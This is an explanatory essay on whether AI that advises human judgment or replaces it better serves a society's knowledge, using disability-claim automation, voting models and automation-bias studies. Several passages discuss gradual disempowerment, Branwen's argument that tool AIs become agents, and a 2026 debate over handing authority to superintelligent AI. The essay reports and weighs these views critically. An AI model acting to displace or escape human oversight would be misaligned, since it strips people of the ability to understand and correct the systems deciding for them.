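# AI that supports human judgment and AI that replaces it: effects on what a society knows

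## What it means for AI to support a judgment or to replace it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take part in work that used to depend on human judgment, such as deciding whether a scan shows a tumour, whether a borrower will repay, or whether a claimant is too ill to work. Some systems give a person information or advice and leave the conclusion to that person. Others produce the conclusion themselves, and it takes effect without anyone having formed a view of the case. Researchers usually call the first augmentation and the second automation. Much of the debate about the two concerns jobs or the fairness of individual decisions, but the choice between them may also affect what a society as a whole knows.

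A judgment here is a conclusion someone reaches by weighing evidence that does not settle the matter on its own. Deciding whether a claimant's back pain rules out every job she could otherwise do takes a good deal of judgment, while adding up the months she has paid into an insurance fund takes none. Judgments can be better or worse even when nobody can check them right away, and people hold them with some degree of confidence, stated or not.

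Decision support means that AI supplies information, analysis or advice and a person reaches the conclusion. Its common form is the AI advisor, which recommends an answer for a person to accept or reject. Decision replacement means that AI reaches the conclusion, which takes effect without a person forming their own. The difference therefore depends on whether a person forms a judgment, which is hard to check. If an officer approves forty recommended rulings in a morning without opening a file, the AI officially supports her judgment, but by this definition it has replaced her judgment. Researchers study how often people behave this way through experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion and neglect evidence against it. Legal definitions of an automated decision vary in where they draw the line between support and replacement.

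Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, defines "epistemics" as "how we make sense of the world and figure out what's true". Societal epistemics is how well a society gathers evidence, forms beliefs, corrects errors, and keeps and extends its knowledge. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, separates AI's effects on individual users from its effects on society. It attributes the societal effects to the compounding of many individual interactions and to changes in the shared infrastructure of knowledge. We should consider society separately because, when individual effects compound, what helps each member can hurt the group.

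### Four stages, each automated by degree

Engineers who design cockpits and control rooms faced the choice between support and replacement long before language models existed. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, *Automation* (2003), defines automation as a device or system that independently accomplishes a function a human formerly carried out. The definition applies to single functions, and a job contains many, so a designer can automate some and leave the others to people.

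In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out an early scale of the options, with ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. At the next three, it lists the options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one. At the fifth, it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at the sixth, it does so unless the operator objects within a set time. At the seventh, it acts and then always informs the operator. At the eighth, it informs the operator only on request, and at the ninth, only at its own discretion. At the tenth, it acts and ignores the operator.

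A single ladder has a flaw: it treats every gain in automation as a loss of human control. A machine that fetches a file in seconds has automated something completely and taken no decision from anyone. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by dividing a task into four stages and giving each stage its own level:

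1. Acquiring information: collecting the raw material.
2. Analysing it: sorting, summarising, inferring and predicting.
3. Selecting a decision: choosing among the possible courses.
4. Acting: carrying the choice out.

Even a rough scale of low, medium and high automation at each of the four stages (acquisition, analysis, selection and action) gives 81 combinations. "Augment" and "automate" each cover a range of these combinations. AI supports a judgment when acquisition and analysis are highly automated and selection has low or moderate automation. It replaces the judgment when selection and action both run without a person. Many real systems fall between the two.

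Parasuraman and colleagues proposed the scheme as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and they warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Someone who used to read records and now reads a machine's summary of them has a different job and can make different mistakes. Researchers dispute how well the scheme predicts such changes. In an exchange with David Kaber, another human factors specialist, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of his criticism of the evidence for such predictions, and with his point that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000, with some concern, that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. The scheme is therefore useful for describing what a system does, but learning how people will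 behave when they use it requires observation.

### A disability claim on the grid

Consider a public office that rules on disability claims. Five arrangements, each with more automation than the last, look like this.

| Arrangement | Acquiring | Analysing | Selecting | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI fetches the records | AI | Officer | Officer | Officer |
| AI also summarises them | AI | AI, then officer | Officer | Officer |
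| AI also recommends a ruling | AI | AI, then officer | AI proposes, officer chooses | Officer |
| AI decides unless vetoed | AI | AI | AI, unless officer objects | AI, after a delay |
| AI decides alone | AI | AI | AI | AI |

Heavy caseloads and long records create pressure to move down this table. According to the *Phase One Report* (2025) of the National Academy of Social Insurance's task force on AI and disability benefits, the US Social Security Administration receives about 2.2 million disability claims a year. The wait for an initial ruling grew from 110 days in 2017 to 231 days in August 2024. One claimant's medical records can exceed 1,000 pages, and by one estimate half of that material repeats reports of earlier visits.

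The first stage is fetching records. *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims* (Robles, 2026) quotes an agency official who said that a data exchange now delivers complete, structured records "within seconds or minutes". The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a separate disability programme for former soldiers, has a tool called Automated Decision Support for similar retrieval work. The department says the tool "is not intended to replace trained claims processors" (Government Executive, 2026). That is clearly right at this stage, because the officer still reads the records, weighs the evidence and decides the claim. Faster retrieval does little, though, for claimants who had no insurance and saw no doctor, because they have almost no records to retrieve.

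Summarising takes a tool further into the judgment, because choosing which ten pages of a thousand an officer sees first is already part of weighing the evidence. Some state examiners who handle Social Security claims use a program called IMAGEN, which organises a medical file and brings the key evidence to the front. The VA has used an automated summary sheet for the same purpose. *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023), by the VA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), discusses that sheet. A note on the sheet warns that the system does not check every source of potentially relevant medical information, and claims processors still have a duty to search and review the evidence. The warning matters because an officer who does not know that something was left out cannot disagree with the omission.

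An officer who is given a recommendation sees an answer before she has formed her own. *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026) is testimony to Congress by the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. It says the VA has reported that generative AI, which writes text, will be capable of "preliminary adjudication" of disability claims. Advice can also arrive after the person has reached a conclusion. Social Security's Insight program examines draft opinions by the judges who hear appeals, and flags weaknesses and inconsistencies in them. The grid has no axis for whether advice comes before or after a person's own conclusion, yet that order greatly affects whether she forms one at all.

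The veto arrangement is the hardest to classify, because the same software can support judgment or replace it depending on the officer's workload. Suppose the office sends out each AI ruling after five days unless an officer objects. If she reads every file, she is judging the claims, and the software only saves her typing. If she must oversee 200 rulings in an eight-hour day, she has 2.4 minutes for each, and a file may run to 1,000 pages. At that pace, the lack of an objection is very weak evidence about the claim, and the software has replaced her judgment.

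One system that already decides alone handles death benefits. Since May 2020, the VA has automated some claims by survivors of veterans who died of service-related conditions. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) describes a system that scans documents such as death certificates, extracts data and applies fixed rules. If a claim satisfies all the rules, the system can issue the decision, the award and the letter with no human involvement. Otherwise the claim goes to staff, so the system can approve a claim but never deny one. This takes little intelligence, because people made the judgment once, in general terms, when they wrote the rules, and the system applies it thousands of times.

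Robert Orifici, the VA's deputy chief information officer, told a House subcommittee that a trained employee decides every disability claim and that the department's tools "support human decision-making" (U.S. Medicine, *AI helps VA decrease claims backlogs, GAO warns of unintended consequences*). His statement covered only disability claims, so the death-benefit system does not contradict it. But the department's systems fall in two distant regions of the grid, so a question such as "does the VA use AI to decide?" has no single answer.

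### Five yardsticks

To judge whether an arrangement is good for what a society knows, we need measures that apply to both ends of the grid. Five such measures recur throughout the evidence.

Accuracy is the share of conclusions that are right. Measuring it requires a standard of truth, and public offices often have only a proxy. The National Academy of Social Insurance estimates that 48% of the initial Social Security denials that claimants appeal end in an award. That suggests many early mistakes but is not an exact measure of them, because the people who appeal are not a random sample and some bring new evidence.

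Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a well-calibrated advisor is "80% sure" of each of a hundred rulings, about eighty should turn out right. An advisor that is right 80% of the time and presents every answer as certain is accurate but badly calibrated. Calibration may matter as much as accuracy to a person with limited time, because they can use a well-calibrated advisor's confidence to decide which answers to check.

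Independence and variety are properties of a group's judgments. Two judgments are independent when an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. Judgments are varied when people bring different evidence and methods to a question. Neither property is useful in every setting. Variety helps when somebody pools or compares the judgments. Award rates among Social Security's appeal judges, for example, have ranged from 10% to 90%, and a claimant who is assigned a severe judge gains nothing from the existence of lenient ones.

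A community's stock of shared knowledge consists of the records, published findings and precedents it can build on, and the skills that older staff pass to newer ones. US law requires the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to state the findings in a claimant's favour, which bind later decision-makers unless there are strong grounds to overturn them. The VA's Office of Inspector General estimated that at least 7,000 of about 8,100 automated grants to survivors between September 2023 and August 2024 lacked these findings. The survivors received their money, but the record was missing facts that a later official might need to rely on.

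The fifth is the ability to find and correct errors, which can be poor even when most decisions are right, as the death-benefit system shows. Available evidence supported most of the grants, though at least 2% contained errors that affected payment, worth at least $2.7 million. Both of the inspectors' samples consisted of automated decisions, so these figures cannot show whether staff would have done better. But in April 2020, the month before the rollout, an analyst reported that the automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. The responsible service closed the report that month and changed nothing. Inspectors found the same fault in the 2023–24 decisions, and similar errors in a further twenty from autumn 2025. The service's main quality checklist for automated decisions mostly covered whether the outcome was correct, and left out many of the legal and procedural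 checks that staff decisions undergo.

A defect in a fixed rule recurs in every case the rule covers until someone repairs it. It is also easier to repair, because one change to the rule corrects every later decision, whereas changing a bad habit among hundreds of officers takes years of training. Automation therefore makes noticing an error more important, and whether anyone does depends on who still checks the decisions.

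### How every judge can improve while the group gets worse

Scores on these yardsticks can move in opposite directions, and a small calculation shows how. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question by majority vote. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are, which has the probability

P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k), summed over k from 51 to 101,

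where C(101, k) counts the ways to choose k people out of 101. The result is about 98%. On average 60.6 people answer correctly, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so the majority fails only when the count lands some two standard deviations below its average. With three judges the figure is 65%, with eleven it is 75%, and it climbs towards certainty as the group grows. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result in 1785, and it now bears the name of Condorcet's jury theorem. It has a grim counterpart: if each person is right less than half the time, a bigger group does worse.

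If everyone now copies the same AI advisor, which is right 80% of the time, each person's accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. But the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to 80%, because 101 copies of one answer contain no more information than one. Over 1,000 questions, the group makes 200 mistakes instead of about 20.

The damage can occur even if people copy only some of the time. Suppose each person copies the advisor on a randomly chosen share of the questions and judges the rest alone.

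| Share of answers copied | Accuracy of each person | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 98% |
| One in ten | 62% | 96% |
| One in six | 63% | 90% |
| One in four | 65% | 83% |
| One in two | 70% | 80% |
| All | 80% | 80% |

The drop is steep at first. Once more than one in six people follow the advisor, its mistakes usually decide the vote. When the advisor is wrong, only the people who judged alone can be right. If they make up five-sixths of the group and 60% of them are right, correct votes come to half. A study that measured only individual accuracy would show an improvement in every row.

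When 101 people judge independently, a close vote such as 52 to 49 is a sign that the question is hard. That sign disappears when they all copy the same advisor, because the vote is then 101 to 0 whether the advisor is right or wrong. The group loses both accuracy and the disagreement that might have led someone to check.

The advisor can still help the group if the 101 people vote first and someone then adds its answer to the tally. If its errors are independent of theirs, the best weight for its answer is the ratio of the log odds, ln(0.8/0.2) ÷ ln(0.6/0.4), or about 3.4 votes. With that weight, the advisor raises the majority's accuracy slightly above 98%, whereas in the earlier arrangement the same advisor lowered it by eighteen points.

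The example overstates the crowd's accuracy. Real people read the same newspapers and train at the same schools, so their errors overlap even without AI, and a realistic figure for the crowd would often be well below 98%. An advisor that was right 99% of the time would beat even the ideal crowd, and copying it would improve the group's answers as well as each person's, at least for as long as it stayed that accurate and somebody could tell if it stopped. Many judgments are also made by one person rather than by a vote. If an advisor raises an officer's accuracy on disability claims from 60% to 80%, more claimants get the right answer, but the pattern of the remaining mistakes changes. Officers who judge alone make errors across all kinds of claim, and a colleague or an appeal judge who sees the case differently may catch some of them. When officers follow the same advisor, their errors fall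 on the same kinds of claim, and a colleague who reviews the case with that advisor is likely to repeat them.

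## Three views of whether the difference matters

The voting example shows that one AI advisor can leave a group better or worse informed, depending on how accurate it is and when people consult it. Researchers and AI developers disagree about which outcome is typical, and they hold three views that are all older than language models. Some think AI that supports human judgment is better for what a society knows than AI that replaces it, because people keep thinking. Others think the two become much the same once a system is in daily use. Others think replacement is often the better choice.

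### Support keeps people thinking

In the spring and summer of 1957, the psychologist and computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider kept a record of what his intellectual work consisted of. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) reports that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six sets of results on how background noise affects the intelligibility of speech. No two experimenters had measured noise in the same way, so he spent several hours calculating to make the data comparable, and then saw what he needed to know within seconds. He was also embarrassed to find that he often chose which problems to attempt by how much clerical work they involved.

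Licklider acknowledged that a study of one scientist, himself, was weak evidence, but it suggested a division of labour. People would set goals, form hypotheses, choose criteria and evaluate results, while machines would do the searching, calculating and plotting in between. Licklider thought finding the right question was often harder than answering it, and he wanted computers to help people find it too. He also wanted people on hand for very unlikely situations, because there are so many kinds that their combined probability is often too large to neglect. The computers of his day could do nothing in a case their programmers had not foreseen. Modern AI is more flexible, so this part of the argument now depends on how well a system copes with cases unlike those in its training.

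Licklider distinguished this partnership from what he called "semi-automatic" systems. Engineers had tried to automate these systems fully, fallen short, and left the remaining work to people, who were there more to help the machine than to be helped by it. The officer who approves forty rulings in a morning works in such a system.

The engineer Douglas Engelbart extended the idea from one scientist to a group. His *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their needs, and solve it. By this definition, an answer without understanding achieves only part of the aim. Engelbart imagined an architect using a computer to design a building on a hillside. The computer works out that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect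 decides what to do about it. The computer stores the architect's reasoning with the design, so another architect or the client can go through it and attach notes.

In a later scene, Engelbart imagined a team working on a shared structure of arguments. A member who disagrees with a colleague attaches an objection to the exact step in dispute and marks it as a point the team must settle. The team keeps a record of its arguments as well as its conclusions, so newcomers can see why their predecessors believed something and whether the reasons still hold. A character says that three people working this way seem more than three times as effective as one, but the scene is fictional and Engelbart had no measurements to support the claim.

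In *A Beautiful Mind* (2025), Sean Koon of the Southern California Permanente Medical Group applies Engelbart's aim to current AI. He criticises the usual AI advisor for a "recommend and defend" approach, in which it gives an answer and then explains how it got there. This does little to help the user reason about the case. He prefers "pre-conclusive" tools, which contribute to a person's reasoning and leave the conclusion to the person. A doctor could propose a diagnosis and ask the AI for the evidence for and against it. A newspaper reader could ask which steps in an article are fallacious, rather than whether the article is true.

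Koon also worries that over-reliance can perpetuate itself. Once an AI beats people on some narrow measure, its users have a reason to rely on it more. They then stop considering anything the measure leaves out, and eventually nobody is able to notice the omission. In a disability office, the measure might be the share of rulings that survive an appeal. A system could score well while wrongly denying people who are too ill to appeal. Officers who still read files and meet claimants might notice these errors, which the score would not reflect.

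In *Creating "Full-Stack" Hybrid Reasoning Systems that Prioritize and Enhance Human Intelligence* (2025), Koon concedes that people are biased, hasty and short-sighted, and will bring these weaknesses to any work they do with AI. He concludes that improving human reasoning is urgent. Courses in critical thinking reach few people and teach skills years before anyone needs them, whereas an AI tool can raise an opposing argument while someone is deciding.

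The security technologist Bruce Schneier would let either a human or an AI decide factual questions, whichever is more accurate. If an AI were demonstrably better at diagnosing cancer, Schneier (2025) writes in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, "you would take the AI in a second". But some conflicts have no accurate answer. Schneier thinks the right immigration policy, or the balance between one person's music and a neighbour's quiet, depends on what people value. He expects people to keep making such decisions, though machines might apply the rules and send hard cases back to them.

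This argument supports human judgment on only some questions, and it is hard to separate those from the rest. A disability ruling depends on medical facts, but also on how much pain a society expects someone to work through. An officer who denies a claim takes a position on that, and the claimant can demand the officer's reasons and challenge them on appeal. If the officer only passed on an AI's recommendation, she has no reasons of her own to give. Supporters of human judgment value answerability partly because it helps find errors, since people who must defend a conclusion have to examine the basis for it.

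### Use wears the difference away

Everything in the case for support assumes that the person who receives it still forms a judgment. One objection is that the choice of evidence can settle the conclusion before she begins. Suppose a claimant's file contains twenty relevant findings, twelve that favour the claim and eight that count against it. Suppose also that the officer starts with even odds, that the findings are independent, and that each favourable finding doubles the odds while each unfavourable one halves them. If she reads everything, the odds come to

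2^12 ÷ 2^8 = 16 to 1,

or about a 94% chance that the claim is sound. Now suppose an AI summary shows her six of the findings, two in favour and four against. The odds become 2^2 ÷ 2^4, or 1 to 4, which is a 20% chance. Every item in the summary is true and she reasons flawlessly, yet she denies the claim.

She could correct for the selection if she knew how the software made it, but she usually doesn't know. A human clerk who wrote the summary would have the same power over her, though different clerks would at least leave out different things.

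Psychologists often call fast intuition System 1 and slow deliberation System 2. Massimo Chiriatti and colleagues have proposed the name "System 0" for AI that processes information before either does. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, draw on this idea to argue that AI now shapes what people attend to before they consciously deliberate, at a level conventional oversight cannot reach. They think better design can reduce the problem, for instance if AI systems must give justifications, signal uncertainty and draw on varied sources.

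For ordinary readers, the change came with the move from search engines, which rank documents and leave the reader to compare them, to language models, which write a single fluent answer that may hide disagreements among their sources. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) calls the resulting condition "epistemia", in which people accept plausible language in place of an evaluation and feel that they know something without having judged it. The paper argues that good answers are a danger too, because they also make evaluation optional.

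They support this with the stronger claim that language models only continue patterns of words, and that making the models larger improves their fluency but not their validity. This claim is hard to reconcile with AI's recent breakthroughs in mathematics, where a fluent but invalid proof is worthless. But the argument about evaluation doesn't depend on it, and may even become stronger as AI improves, since a reader who has found the last fifty answers correct has little reason to check the next one.

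*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a similar problem in industrial control rooms and cockpits. Designers automate a task because a machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure the machine does it properly. If the machine works faster than the operator and weighs more factors, she cannot check each step and can at best tell whether the result looks acceptable. The designers also leave her the tasks they could not automate, which are often the hardest, while the automation takes away the routine work that kept her in practice. Bainbridge found it ironic that the operator may therefore need more training than before, although she has less to do on a normal day.

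Economic pressure may turn AI that supports human judgment into AI that replaces it. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote early essays on "tool AI", distinguished tools from agents by what they do after working out which action would best achieve an aim. A tool displays the result, while an agent acts on it. Karnofsky thought tools would be very useful and much safer. The writer Gwern Branwen disagrees in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that people who use tools will keep turning them into agents.

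Part of his argument uses Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. Suppose software takes thirty minutes to prepare a ruling and an officer takes thirty minutes to review it. Removing the review would double the speed. If better AI cuts the preparation to three minutes, removing the review would make the process eleven times as fast, because the review now takes thirty of the thirty-three minutes. So as the AI improves, an organisation gains more by dropping the human check.

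Human checks on AI may also become less useful. Branwen describes a form of chess in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used programs to catch blunders. Later, the programs did most of the playing, and people chose among their suggestions. From around 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. Branwen also argues that people rarely want advice for its own sake, just as a driver asks for a route in order to reach the destination.

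Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to whole institutions in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They expect decision-makers in business, government and culture to face pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist to lose out to those who do not. On this account, a society could drift from using AI to support human judgment to using it to replace that judgment, without anyone choosing the change.

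The pressure to remove people from decisions varies by setting. A trading firm that keeps a person in the loop loses money to faster rivals within seconds. A disability office has no rivals, though long waits also create pressure. Branwen allows that regulation, unusual situations and fear of correlated failures may slow or stop the change. The objection about selected evidence applies most strongly to tools that give summaries or answers. A tool that fetches the complete file, or tests a hypothesis the officer has already formed, leaves her much more to decide.

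### Replacement can serve knowledge better

People who favour replacement usually begin by pointing out that unaided human judgment has a poor record in many fields. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as success in training or return to prison. In all but one, the formula was at least roughly as accurate as the clinicians.

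Later reviews covered many more studies and reached a similar result. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) analysed 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in between a third and a half of the studies, and the clinicians did so in 6% to 16%. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006) found a 13% advantage for formulas in its most stringent sample. These margins are modest, and in many studies the two methods were about equally accurate. But the formulas were cheap and far simpler than current AI, and they were compared with trained professionals.

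Meehl also gave the standard counterexample. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would overrule the formula. Defenders of human judgment have relied on such cases ever since, but the cases show only that exceptions exist, not that people can recognise them reliably. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones.

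One reason formulas do well is that they give the same answer to the same case every time. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, define noise as unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be identical. At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters who priced the same risk to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55%. In a standard decomposition of error, noise counts just as much as bias, the average error in one direction:

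mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Suppose disability officers rate how impaired claimants are on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings are correct on average but vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 20 points, so their mean squared error is 0² + 20² = 400. A fixed rule always rates claimants 10 points too low, so its mean squared error is 10² + 0² = 100. By this measure, the biased rule is four times better. The officers' overratings and underratings cancel out in the average, but individual claimants still get wrong ratings.

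Averaging the ratings of five independent officers divides the squared noise by five, giving an error of 80, which is lower than the rule's. But public offices mostly assign each case to one person, since five officers cost five times as much. The rule is easy to correct once somebody discovers the ten-point shortfall, but discovering it requires a measure of impairment that does not come from the rule.

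The case for replacement also has a philosophical side. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig argued that we would know very little if knowing a conclusion required checking it ourselves, as many people feel it does. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. If each had to verify all the evidence personally, nobody would know the result. Hardwig proposed that someone with good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim thereby has good reason to believe the claim. A layperson who insists on judging a technical question alone will usually end up with worse beliefs, so it is sometimes rational not to think for oneself.

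People already defer to experts. A patient lets a cardiologist interpret a heart scan, and the cardiologist trusts the physicists who designed the scanner. People collectively know as much as they do because each person leaves most questions to others. If an AI becomes the best available judge of heart scans, deferring to it continues this practice, and cardiologists can spend the time they save on questions nobody has answered.

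However, Hardwig's principle applies only if the person who defers has good reason to trust the expert. With human experts, that reason comes from their training, their reputation and rivals who would gain by exposing a mistake. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would deny that a language model has reasons of the relevant kind at all. A defender of replacement can answer that a long record of correct answers is reason enough to trust it, but someone has to find out which answers were correct. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, while a disability office may learn only what an appeal judge thought, and a government may never learn whether its immigration policy was right. The case for replacement is strongest where outcomes are known quickly and do not depend on the AI's own decision.

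Even some leading advocates of AI that supports human judgment expect that role to be temporary for factual tasks. Schneier thinks the best AI will eventually outperform any human-AI pair on such tasks, as happened in chess. Licklider was willing to concede that machines would dominate thought in the distant future. He thought the partnership might last ten years or five hundred, and expected that period to be the most creative in human history.

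### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public over how far replacement should go. Mills (2026) reported on attitudes inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. According to her sources, some employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI (AI far more intelligent than people). An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often advocated human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

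The argument Mills describes resembles Meehl's on a much larger scale. Its proponents say that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational and perhaps unethical. By analogy, they argue that if statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. The analogy works well for decisions that resemble driving, where failures are easy to count and everyone agrees they are bad, but it helps much less when people disagree about what counts as success.

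Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei. In a February interview, Amodei said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people will want to turn decisions over to AI. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge, even where AI would decide better. The remark most relevant to collective knowledge is from November 2024, when he suggested that AI systems could become the principal investigators who lead research projects and give orders to people. AI would then choose the questions and criteria, which Licklider had reserved for people.

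Several rivals objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", as Castro (2026) reported in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already criticised the AI industry's assumption that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. He called this assumption the "silent consensus" in a Harvard lecture that he later published as *The Silent Consensus* (2026). He said people in the industry share it because they think the change is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. The Harvard Crimson reported the lecture in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). The assumption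 Ball criticised is closer to Branwen's prediction than to Meehl's argument, since someone can expect competition to push people aside and still regret it.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He argued that even if an autocracy could decide faster, that would not justify one. In Castro's account, Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He also said deployment may need to slow or stop in some cases, including when AI is used to build its successors without adequate human supervision. He accused unnamed rivals of using phrases about human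 control as "positioning" while they built much the same products. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times, in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

The distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, and it resembles Schneier's idea that people set the rules and machines apply them. It is clearest when the rules are written down, as in the automated system for veterans' death benefits, where officials decided the policy and can read, amend and defend it. It is less clear when an AI learns to rule on disability claims from past decisions. Each ruling is a single task, but together the rulings on two million claims a year amount to a policy on who counts as disabled, and nobody may have written that policy down. Whether AI governs in such a case depends on whether people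 can still find out what the policy is and change it.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has a related fear. In comments that Castro quotes, he imagines a future in which people no longer understand finance, politics or science because they can't comprehend the systems that run them. Voters in that future could keep all their formal powers and still not know how to use them. The democratic control that Amodei insists on therefore requires a society that knows a good deal about what its machines are doing.

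### The facts that would decide between the views

Part of this disagreement is about values. Someone may want people rather than AI to decide immigration policy, even if people would decide it badly, and no experiment will refute that preference. But the claims about knowledge depend on facts that researchers can investigate.

The most basic question is whether people still judge for themselves once an AI has advised them. If they can tell bad advice from good, the main objection to AI that supports judgment fails. If they mostly adopt whatever advice they see, much of what organisations call decision support is already replacement, and arguing about which is better has little practical point.

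People might also judge for themselves without improving the decisions. Based on Meehl's evidence, a person who can overrule an AI would probably make its decisions worse on average. Licklider would expect people to be useful in the rare cases the machine handles badly. So it matters whether a person with AI advice is more accurate than the AI alone, and the measured accuracy of human-AI pairs depends heavily on the kind of task.

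Using AI to improve accuracy today may also reduce people's ability later. Bainbridge's argument implies that people who work with automation will get worse at the work they are supposed to check. The case for support depends on this loss being small, or at least avoidable through better design. A defender of replacement can accept a large loss of skill in a task that nobody will need to do again, as most people have accepted losing the ability to calculate square roots by hand. The loss is more serious if someone must recognise when the system has failed or take over from it.

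Effects on shared knowledge and on the variety of opinion need separate evidence, because they are not a simple sum of results for individuals. Hardwig's example shows how deferring to others can increase what a community knows. In a formal model of knowledge collapse, however, people who get good answers from AI may stop doing the learning that once added to shared knowledge. It is also uncertain whether AI tools for deliberation improve a group's understanding of complex systems, as Engelbart hoped. They might only help people agree, and a group can agree on a mistaken account of how an economy or an epidemic works.

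It remains unclear whether AI introduced to support decisions will stay in that role, in practice and in law. If Branwen is right, organisations will reduce human review as AI gets faster, even where they began with good intentions. Legislators can require a human decision, but such a law protects judgment only if the person has the time, evidence and authority to disagree.

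## Do people still judge for themselves once an AI has advised them?

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to fly a simple flight simulator and watch a set of gauges. Some students also had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended what to do. The computer was very reliable but made occasional mistakes, while the gauges were always right. The students with the computer did worse at monitoring than those who had only the gauges.

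People using a decision aid can make two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the aid did not flag it, as when a disability officer never looks for a scan that an AI summary left out. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong prompt even though other evidence contradicts it, as when the officer denies a claim because the AI recommends denial, although the file in front of her supports the claimant. Teaching her to question the AI's recommendations would help only with errors of commission. Recent experiments with AI advisors mostly measure that kind of error, because the AI in them nearly always offers an answer, so they probably miss part of the problem.

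### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or deliberation. They tested for it in three experiments with 1,372 participants, and registered their predictions in advance. Participants took a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the original test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

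Participants with AI access could consult a chatbot on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others, each time with a short explanation. In the first experiment, with 359 participants, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and those who consulted it when it was wrong followed its answer about four times in five.

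The size of the effect can be expressed as Cohen's h, a standard measure of the distance between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √0.710 − 2 arcsin √0.315 ≈ 0.81.

Across three experiments, participants' odds of answering correctly were about 16 times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong.

The four-in-five figure overstates the harm. People without the chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and the puzzles are designed to prompt one particular mistake. Someone who would have answered 10 cents anyway, and gets the same answer from the chatbot, counts as having surrendered even though the chatbot didn't change her answer. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. Shaw and Nave also inferred the lack of scrutiny from people's answers rather than observing it directly. A participant who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing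 would look the same in their data as one who copied the answer without reading.

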